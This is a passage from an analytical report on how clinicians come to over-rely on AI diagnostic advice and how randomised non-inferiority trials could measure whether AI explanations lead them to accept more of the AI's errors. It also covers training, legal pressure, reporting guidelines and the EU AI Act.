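Whether a student accepts wrong advice also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Suppose two hypothetical students favour the right drug, one with 95% certainty and the other with 55%, and both put the rest of their probability on the wrong drug, which the AI then recommends. By the calculation used earlier for that experiment, the recommendation multiplies the odds on the wrong drug by about 11. The confident student is then 64% sure of the right drug and keeps it, while the unsure student is 10% sure and switches.

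If an explanation multiplies the odds of error by a further 1.5, the confident student's chance of being right falls from 64% to 54%. The unsure student's chance falls only from 10% to 7%, because the bare recommendation had already lowered it so much. So the explanation need not do the most harm to the people whom wrong advice harms most. In this model, it does the most harm to someone who starts with the right answer and is left wavering by the bare advice.

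Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may be more prone to adopt an AI's wrong predictions on harder cases, such as images of dark skin. In their study, physicians working alone were 4.6 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, though this difference could be due to chance. With an AI trained to perform evenly across skin tones, the gap was 2.9 points. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which the gap among primary care physicians widened when the AI was only 47% accurate.

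None of the mammography studies varied an explanation or anything else meant to raise trust, so they measured only the harm of wrong advice, not whether raising trust adds to it. Evidence about that added harm in specialists is scarcer and more reassuring. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, for example, radiologists followed about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses whether or not the AI showed step-by-step reasoning.

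Specialists also differ from one another. In the eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised average accuracy, but 34 did better with them, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Each dermatologist saw only 16 images, so some of this variation must be chance. The counts don't separate right from wrong advice, so the 20 who did worse may have accepted more errors or rejected more good advice.

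### Seeing the AI's answer first

A doctor who sees the AI's "pneumonia" beside the film from the start may look for pneumonia and stop there. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Xu and colleagues randomly varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some diagnosed each image alone and then saw the answer. Others saw the image and the answer together, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. They report in the abstract that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both laypeople and physicians when the AI was wrong. Zewe and Columbia University both repeat this finding and recommend that people form their own view first.

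The evidence in the preprint is weaker than these accounts suggest. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, for those who saw written explanations. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had an average of 19 physicians, so that rise represents about three or four people. It also depends on the "deferential" label, which partly measures skill.

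If the rise is real, it would be the study's only sign that explanations can make physicians accept more errors, and the effect would depend on physicians seeing the explanation before making their own judgement. This is plausible, because a physician who hasn't yet made a diagnosis is closer to the layperson's position, but a larger trial is needed to test it.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. Seeing the AI's answer first may have led people to accept more of both its right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In Everett and colleagues' study, where the AI was at least as accurate as the clinicians, they scored slightly higher when they saw its analysis first. A hospital that makes doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may therefore stop them from accepting some errors but also lead them to reject some useful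 corrections, as happened when Buçinca and colleagues made laypeople stop and think.

### Twenty hours of training

Hospitals often try to prevent over-reliance by teaching staff about AI. Before their trial of coloured warning lights, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half of the physicians received ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations on six written cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. They had 75 minutes. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

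Physicians given ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with ordinary recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed group received sound advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group averaged about 28 points lower on the three cases with planted errors. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the AI's advice.

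The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled. But it doesn't show that training fails, because, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, there was no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, which would mean the course helped a lot. Or they might have lost only 5, if learning what AI can do had made the trained physicians trust it more. The trial also compared flawed advice with sound advice, so part of the 14-point difference comes from the benefit of sound advice rather than harm from the errors.

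General training may have limited benefits. Like an overall accuracy figure, it can make a doctor warier of the AI's advice in general, but it doesn't show which recommendation is wrong.

Some people also seem more inclined than others to question a plausible answer. Xu and colleagues gave their physicians and students a short test of reflective thinking. One question asks how long mould takes to cover half a loaf of bread if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole loaf in 40 days. The intuitive answer is 20 days, but the correct answer is 39. Each extra point on the test was associated with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential, after adjustment for medical role and knowledge of skin disease. This is only a correlation, and nobody has shown that a course can teach people to question plausible answers.

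### What clinicians learn from the AI's mistakes

Doctors might learn to accept fewer of the AI's errors if they were told each time it misled them, but such feedback did not fully protect the students in Khanna and colleagues' study. They learned the right answer after every case and still did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of one group accepted the first wrong recommendation after seeing four correct ones.

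Early experience with a good system tends to build trust. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row. This could easily happen in practice, since an AI that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting its first ten cases right. The study differed from ordinary use mainly in the later cases, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Clinicians who use a better system see fewer errors, so they have fewer chances to learn what its errors look like.

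Ward staff also discover an AI's false alarms more easily than the cases it misses. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to possible sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff can discover a false alert by examining the patient, but a missed case produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to check. Nurses may therefore learn to distrust the alerts while still assuming that a patient without one doesn't have sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that clinicians had used the model routinely without recognising how poorly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

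Long use of AI may also weaken the skill clinicians need to catch errors. The same review describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find polyps during colonoscopy. In the three months before its introduction, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

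The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall. It also did not test how the endoscopists responded to wrong advice. But if routine use erodes unaided skill, experienced clinicians who resist wrong advice at first may not keep doing so. A trial that tests clinicians in their first week with a system would then underestimate how many errors they accept after a year.

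### Pressure to agree with the AI

Clinicians may also accept AI advice because disagreeing with it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice cases run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. In another, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

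A radiologist who knows how AI advice affects legal liability has a reason to go along with the AI whatever it suggests. Following up on what the AI flags avoids the worst legal position, and agreeing when the AI finds nothing offers some protection if disease turns up later.

Such pressure can lower a doctor's threshold for accepting AI advice without changing the doctor's trust in it. To use invented figures, a doctor who considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up scan should order the scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5%. If a flag from the AI makes a miss twice as bad for the doctor, the doctor will order the scan whenever the chance is above about 2.6%. The doctor may therefore order it even while thinking the flag is almost certainly false. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

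The mock trials measured jurors' verdicts, not doctors' behaviour, so they don't show that fear of a lawsuit makes doctors accept more errors. In both cases the radiologist had missed a real disease, so the verdicts don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who acted on a false alarm from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may also be liable for the misdiagnosis. It cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. How strongly doctors feel pushed to agree with the AI probably depends on which of these risks they hear about.

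Jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Knowing the rate made disagreement with the AI easier to defend in court, though hospitals might use the same figure to raise clinicians' trust in an accurate system. Bettelheim also cites related research in which double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, if the doctor has time to do it. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could ease the pressure on doctors to agree with an AI they distrust, but they might also reduce the penalty for accepting its errors unchecked.

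## How a trial should test for over-reliance

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether written explanations would make its doctors accept more of the wrong readings from its chest X-ray AI. It could run a randomised trial, which would assign doctors by chance to two groups, or arms, over the same period. One arm would see the AI's readings with explanations, and the other would see the readings alone. If the hospital instead compared accepted errors before and after adding explanations, changes in the doctors, the patients or the AI over that time could also explain any difference.

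### The same advice in both arms

Both arms need to see the same AI readings of the same films, which was not the case in Yan and colleagues' comparison of o3 with and without tools. Researchers can ensure this by running the AI once before the trial and saving its full output. One arm sees all of it and the other only the final reading. The same method works for heat maps, cited sources and confidence scores. To test a training course, researchers would show both arms the same output but train only one arm beforehand.

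Each doctor should also see a mixture of right and wrong readings, as in ordinary use.

A trial can mix correct and wrong advice without measuring the harm from explanations. In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered a plan that closely matches Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians, with planted errors in only one arm. This design measures the harm from wrong advice. To measure the harm from explanations, the researchers would have had to plant the same errors in both arms and explain the advice in only one.

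A trial that includes AI errors in both arms produces four acceptance rates, one for correct readings and one for incorrect readings in each arm. In the invented hospital described earlier, the persuasive text raised acceptance of correct readings by 15 points and of incorrect readings by 20. Statisticians call the first effect minus the second the interaction, which here is −5 points. The informative box also raised acceptance of correct readings by 15 points but did not change acceptance of incorrect ones, so its interaction was +15 points.

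A positive interaction doesn't by itself show that an intervention is safe. If acceptance rose by 30 points for correct AI readings and 15 points for incorrect ones, the interaction would be the difference, +15, but doctors would be accepting many more errors. Researchers should therefore report the effects on acceptance of correct and incorrect readings separately, along with the interaction.

They can also estimate the interaction with a probit regression, which uses the same z scale as d′. The interaction is then the change in d′, about −0.01 for the persuasive text and +0.51 for the box.

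### Two primary outcomes

The trial needs two primary outcomes, which are the results by which researchers commit in advance to judge it. One is how often clinicians accept correct advice, and the other is how often they accept incorrect advice. The intervention succeeds only if acceptance of correct advice rises and acceptance of incorrect advice does not rise by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. Final accuracy is a poor substitute because it can improve while clinicians accept more errors.

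Measuring how often doctors accept correct advice also guards against a misleading result on how often they accept errors. If doctors never read the explanations, they will accept no more errors than doctors in the other arm, and the explanations will look safe. If they accept more correct advice, the explanations had some effect on their decisions.

Researchers should measure trust as a secondary outcome, because if the explanations don't raise it, the trial can't show what happens when trust rises. But asking about trust before each decision might prompt doctors to examine the advice more closely. Choudhury and colleagues put the accept-or-reject question first for a similar reason. A short questionnaire before the first case and after the last would interfere less. Researchers could also ask a few randomly chosen doctors to rate individual recommendations.

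Researchers also have to define acceptance precisely. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive-care clinicians often accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected other parts or delayed acting. A trial could therefore let doctors order a test or ask a colleague before giving a final plan. Graders who don't know which trial group the doctor was in could then judge whether the plan contains the AI's error. A missing answer shouldn't count as a rejection, since that would make the intervention look safer than it is.

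### How to show that a rise is small

Most trials test whether there is a difference. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, and call a rise in accepted errors significant if the whole range is above zero. If the range includes zero, they may report "no significant increase". A small trial may miss even a large increase, so this result does not show that explanations are safe, though readers can easily take it that way.

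A non-inferiority test instead checks whether the whole range is below the margin. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that researchers developed these tests to find out whether a new treatment is at most slightly less effective than the standard one. Drug regulators also use them to assess side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptably large amount. The same test suits trials of AI explanations, which may have the side effect of leading clinicians to accept more of the AI's errors.

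The trials below are invented and have a margin of 10 points. For simplicity, the intervals treat every decision as independent.

| Decisions on wrong advice, per arm | Accepted without and with explanations | Change (95% interval) | Significant rise? | Rise shown to be under 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% and 42.5% | +12.5 (−8 to +33) | No | No |
| 330 | 30% and 32% | +2 (−5 to +9) | No | Yes |
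| 2,000 | 30% and 35% | +5 (+2 to +8) | Yes | Yes |

The trials with 40 and 330 decisions per arm both found no significant rise in acceptance of wrong advice. But the smaller trial's result is compatible with explanations adding 33 accepted errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so it provides almost no reassurance. The larger trial's result makes a rise of 10 or more per 100 unlikely.

Published results that seem reassuring can fail this test. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 melanoma study, explanations produced no significant rise in agreement with wrong advice, but the interval extended to a rise of 10.9 points. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses, but a rough interval for the difference runs from 10 points lower to 14 points higher. That interval would be wider if it accounted for each radiologist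 making several of the decisions.

The trial with 2,000 decisions per arm shows that an intervention can pass the test even though it almost certainly makes people accept more errors. Cuzick and Sasieni describe a real example, the TARGIT-A breast cancer trial, which compared radiotherapy given during surgery with conventional radiotherapy. The margin was 2.5 percentage points for cancer returning in or near the same place. After five years, cancer had returned in 2.33% of women who had the new treatment and 1.02% of the others. The new treatment met the margin, although its recurrence rate was more than twice as high. With longer follow-up, the rates were 5.26% and 2.07%, a gap larger than the original margin. A trial of explanations should therefore report the estimated rise in accepted errors and its interval, as well as whether the intervention passed.

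Careless conduct usually hides a real benefit in a trial designed to find a difference, but it makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to pass. The European Medicines Agency warns that anything that makes the arms of a non-inferiority trial look more alike than they are raises the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority. For example, a doctor in the explanation arm might click past every explanation. Trials normally analyse all participants in the arm they were assigned to, but Cuzick and Sasieni point out that this makes a non-inferiority test too lenient. They recommend also analysing only the participants who followed the protocol, here the doctors who opened the explanations, and requiring both analyses to pass.

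A trial could also add a third arm of doctors who read the same films without AI. Comparing them with the other arms would show how often wrong advice misled doctors. If the AI's errors were so obvious that doctors ignored them all, the trial could not show whether explanations make errors more persuasive. Drug researchers sometimes add a placebo arm for a similar reason, to check that their trial can detect a known effect.

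### Choosing the margin

A margin of 10 percentage points allows up to 10 more accepted errors per 100 pieces of wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, that is up to 20 more per 1,000 patients.

Cuzick and Sasieni recommend that a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers choose the margin in advance, with a smaller one for more serious outcomes. The panel could start from the expected benefit. Suppose that explanations should raise acceptance of correct readings by 10 points in the invented hospital, where doctors who reject a wrong reading find the right one 60% of the time. The explanations would then correct 8 diagnoses per 100 patients. If the panel thinks an accepted error does five times as much harm as a missed piece of correct advice, a 10-point rise in accepted errors would cancel three-quarters of that benefit:

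0.20 × 0.60 × 10 × 5 = 6

A rise of about 13 points would cancel the entire benefit. Drug regulators often require a new treatment to keep at least half of the standard treatment's benefit. Applying the same rule here would give a margin of about 6.7 points.

A margin set in percentage points can be too generous when doctors accept few errors to begin with. If they accept only 5% of a dangerous kind of error, a rise to 12% might fit within a 10-point margin while more than doubling the number of patients harmed. For such errors, the panel could also limit the relative increase.

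The researchers should also publish the margin before they recruit anyone. Otherwise, if they had already seen a rise of 8 points, they could easily justify a margin of 10. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that researchers need the margin at the planning stage to calculate the sample size, and that trial registration is partly meant to limit selective reporting of outcomes.

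### How many clinicians the trial needs

The sample size depends mainly on decisions about wrong advice, because these are scarcer than decisions about correct advice. Suppose doctors accept 30% of the AI's errors when it gives no explanations, the margin is 10 percentage points, and explanations make no difference. The researchers want an 80% chance that the trial will pass (its power). They also want at most a 2.5% chance of passing if explanations actually raise acceptance by the full 10 points (a one-sided alpha of 0.025), which corresponds to the upper end of a 95% interval.

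In the usual formula, 1.96 comes from the alpha and 0.84 from the power:

decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 330

This assumes 330 independent decisions, but each doctor will make several. Some doctors accept most advice and others question everything, so a doctor's second decision is partly predictable from the first and adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this, as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between doctors. If it is 0.2 and each doctor sees four wrong readings, the trial needs 1.6 times as many decisions:

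1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

That makes 528 decisions, or 132 doctors, in each arm.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a doctor has to read 40 films to see four AI errors. At three minutes a film, this takes two hours. Researchers could shorten the task by recruiting more doctors and giving each one fewer films.

| Wrong readings per doctor | Films per doctor | Doctors per arm | Films read per arm |
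|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 20 | 198 | 3,960 |
| 4 | 40 | 132 | 5,280 |
| 8 | 80 | 99 | 7,920 |

Doubling the number of films each doctor reads from 40 to 80 reduces the number of doctors needed by only 33 per arm. The trial would still need at least 66 doctors per arm, however many films each doctor read.

A trial with a 5-point margin needs four times as many decisions as one with a 10-point margin, or about 528 doctors per arm with four wrong readings each. With a 10-point margin, if explanations really raise acceptance of errors by 3 points, which the panel would tolerate, the trial needs about 277 doctors per arm to have an 80% chance of passing.

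The trial also has to succeed on both primary outcomes. If each had an 80% chance of success and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 64%. Raising the power of the test on wrong advice to 90% would take about 177 doctors per arm. The test on correct advice should need no extra doctors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor who sees four wrong readings also sees 16 correct ones, so a trial with 132 doctors per arm would have about a 97% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 80%.

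In a crossover design, each doctor reads some films with explanations and others without. Comparing doctors with themselves removes the differences between cautious and trusting doctors, so the trial needs fewer doctors. Under the same assumptions, with two wrong readings in each condition, 132 doctors would be enough for the whole trial instead of 264. But what doctors experience in one condition can affect how they behave in the other. A doctor impressed by ten explanations may trust the AI more on the next ten films, even without explanations. This would make the two conditions look more alike and could help an unsafe intervention pass. Separate arms are therefore better for studying trust, which builds up from case to case.

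### Natural or planted errors

Researchers can collect the AI's own mistakes or write wrong recommendations themselves. Khanna and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o's own errors, while Choudhury and colleagues inserted errors deliberately. In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers controlled the advice and presented it as coming from an AI.

The AI's own errors are better for the main test than errors written by researchers. They come with the explanations the AI gives when it is wrong, which might be less convincing than its explanations for correct advice, or just as convincing. A researcher who writes a wrong explanation has to decide how persuasive to make it, and so partly decides the result. Collecting the AI's own errors takes some work, because to find 40 mistakes by an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, researchers would have to run it on about 400 films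 with known diagnoses.

Planted errors are still useful for testing rare dangers, such as a tenfold overdose, that might not appear in 400 cases. They also let researchers write a correct and an incorrect recommendation for every case and randomly choose which one each doctor sees. Otherwise, wrong advice may differ from correct advice in other ways. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise correctness independently of the case and its position in the sequence, so they could not attribute the lower trust in wrong recommendations to the errors alone. The lack of randomisation matters less when comparing two arms, because both see the same wrong advice on the same cases.

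### Realistic or raised error rates

Researchers can shorten a trial by making the AI wrong more often. At an error rate of 50%, a doctor would see four wrong readings in eight films. But doctors who notice so many errors may distrust all of the AI's output, including its explanations, and accept fewer errors than they would from a more accurate one. The trial would be most likely to miss over-reliance on a very accurate AI that doctors have stopped checking.

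If researchers told doctors that the AI is 90% accurate when half its advice is wrong, the doctors might accept many errors because they believed the researchers. The best compromise is probably to keep the error rate close to the real one and recruit more doctors for shorter sessions, as in the table of sample sizes. If researchers have to raise the rate, they could randomly assign some doctors to a realistic rate to see whether the error rate changes the effect of the explanations.

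### Asking for a first judgement

If doctors record a first answer before they see the AI's, as Khanna and colleagues' students did, researchers can tell whether the advice changed it. But committing to an answer can make doctors more resistant to the advice. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared showing advice before and after clinicians made their own assessment, and its clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first.

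For its main result, a randomised trial doesn't need to ask doctors for a judgement before they see the AI's advice. Doctors who would have made the AI's mistake anyway should be about equally common in both arms, so they don't create a difference between them. The trial should therefore show advice the way the hospital intends to show it. If researchers also want to know which doctors gave up a right answer, they can ask a randomly chosen part of each arm for a judgement before showing the advice, and check whether these doctors respond to it differently from the rest.

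### Enough different errors

A trial with hundreds of doctors can still mislead if they all see the same four errors. In Kayser and colleagues' study, explanations made one of the AI's errors more persuasive but helped expose another. A trial that included only one of these kinds of error would give the wrong answer about the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the effect of explanations varies from one error to another with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every doctor saw the same four errors, the average effect would be uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, however many doctors took part. The power of the trial with 132 doctors per arm would fall from 80% to about 37%. If the researchers drew each doctor's four errors at random from a pool of 40, power would be about 73%.

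The statistical model has to allow for this variation. Choudhury and colleagues included random effects for participants and cases, which treat both as samples from a larger population and allow trust to vary between participants and between cases. A trial of explanations should also let the effect of the explanations vary from case to case. Otherwise, its confidence interval will be too narrow when applied to errors outside the trial.

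Researchers may also want to give dangerous errors more weight, but unequal weights make the result less precise. If three of a doctor's four errors have a weight of 1 and the dangerous one has a weight of 10, the four provide about as much information as 1.6 equally weighted errors, because the score depends mostly on the dangerous one. Counting all errors equally in the main analysis and reporting the dangerous ones separately is simpler. The separate analysis can use a smaller margin if the trial has enough dangerous errors.

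Cuzick and Sasieni suggest another approach for groups too small to test separately, applying the overall relative effect to each group's starting rate. If explanations multiply doctors' acceptance of errors by 1.25, acceptance would rise from 40% to 50% for one kind of error and from 8% to 10% for another. This assumes that the relative effect is the same for both kinds.

### Following doctors as habits form

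Doctors may check an AI less carefully after a year of daily use than in a two-hour experiment. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review looked at changes over time. That study found that clinicians' adherence to guidelines increased throughout a two-week trial of AI advice. Clinicians received no feedback on their performance in any of the 45 studies.

Decisions within a session may depend on earlier cases. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants who had trusted the previous recommendation one point more tended to trust the next one about 0.27 points more. Some people may simply be more trusting than others, but the pattern is still a reason to randomise the order of cases. Trust declined over the 21 cases in one of the experiment's two series and stayed about level in the other, so a single short session doesn't reliably show how trust will change over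 time.

A trial could test doctors in their first week, after three months and after a year, with new AI errors each time. The hospital would need to keep explanations switched off for the control arm throughout. Researchers would also need to record who drops out, since the doctors who stay may be the ones who rely on the AI most, with those who tire of it having left.

### Live practice

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. A live trial can show how doctors behave when they are busy and responsible for patients, but researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in one, and they often don't know whether the AI was right.

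Whether a hospital discovers an AI's error may depend on whether the doctor accepted the advice. Suppose an AI wrongly reports no cancer on 100 X-rays. When the AI gives no explanations, doctors accept 30 of these reports and reject 70. The 70 patients have further scans, which reveal their cancers. Of the other 30 patients, only 10 get a cancer diagnosis within the year. The hospital then knows of 80 errors, of which doctors accepted 10. The acceptance rate calculated from its records is 12.5%, but the true rate is 30%.

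If explanations raise doctors' true acceptance of AI errors from 30% to 50%, and all the rejected errors but only a third of the accepted ones come to light, the records will show acceptance rising from 12.5% to 25%. That is a rise of 12.5 points instead of 20, because many cancers go undetected when doctors accept the error, and those cases are missing from the records.

Researchers can reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of cases from both arms, including those in which the doctor accepted the AI's all-clear. The reviewers would need later scans or other evidence that the doctor didn't have, and they shouldn't see the AI's advice. A hospital could also add old films with known diagnoses to the doctors' work and tell the doctor that a film was a test straight after the decision. The doctors could consent to this in advance, knowing that test films would appear but not which ones.

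Patient outcomes alone would probably not reveal over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients. It makes sense to start with written cases, where researchers know the right answers, and run a live trial only if the intervention passes that test.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

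Two guidelines cover the reporting of clinical AI studies. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard guideline for randomised trials. Researchers following it should describe how the AI's output contributed to decisions, what expertise its users needed, and the results of any analysis of the AI's errors. If they did no such analysis, they should explain why.

The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline covers early, small-scale studies in live practice and recommends reporting more about users. Under the guideline, researchers should report how often users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether the advice changed their minds. Researchers should also report significant errors by the system or its users, including their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on patients.

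A study could follow CONSORT-AI or DECIDE-AI without reporting separately how often clinicians accepted correct and incorrect advice. CONSORT-AI's item on errors concerns the AI's performance, and DECIDE-AI's item on agreement does not require separate figures for correct and incorrect advice. Both are reporting guidelines, so neither requires researchers to show clinicians any wrong advice.

### What EU law requires

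Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many AI medical devices. A company must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The company must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

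The article requires companies to make it possible for users to be aware of over-reliance, but it does not limit how many errors users may accept or require a trial to measure how many they do. A company might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but this could make doctors reject more good advice without helping them spot errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on companies that supply AI, it does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital that gives doctors 30 seconds per film may cause over-reliance whatever the supplier tells them.

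Khanna and colleagues criticise another part of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. They propose that regulators require randomised trials of the effects of explanations instead of mandating particular kinds of transparency.

Article 14 will apply later than planned, but its wording is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

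Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to introduce specific rules for them later. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the wider reform of medical device law. On 3 December 2026, the day of the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

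### Reading a trial that reports only higher trust

Many published studies will fall short of this design. If a trial reports that an intervention raised clinicians' trust, these questions help to establish whether it also tested for over-reliance:

- Did clinicians see any wrong advice? If not, the trial can't show whether they would have accepted more of it.
- Does the paper report acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately, both with and without the intervention?
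- Did both groups see the same advice, or did the intervention also change the AI's answers?
- If the paper reports no significant rise in accepted errors, how large a rise does the confidence interval allow, and did the researchers set a margin beforehand?
- How many different errors did clinicians see, who made them, and how serious were they?
- Was the AI more accurate than these clinicians in the cases where they disagreed?
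- Does "trust" mean answers to a questionnaire, or agreement with the AI?
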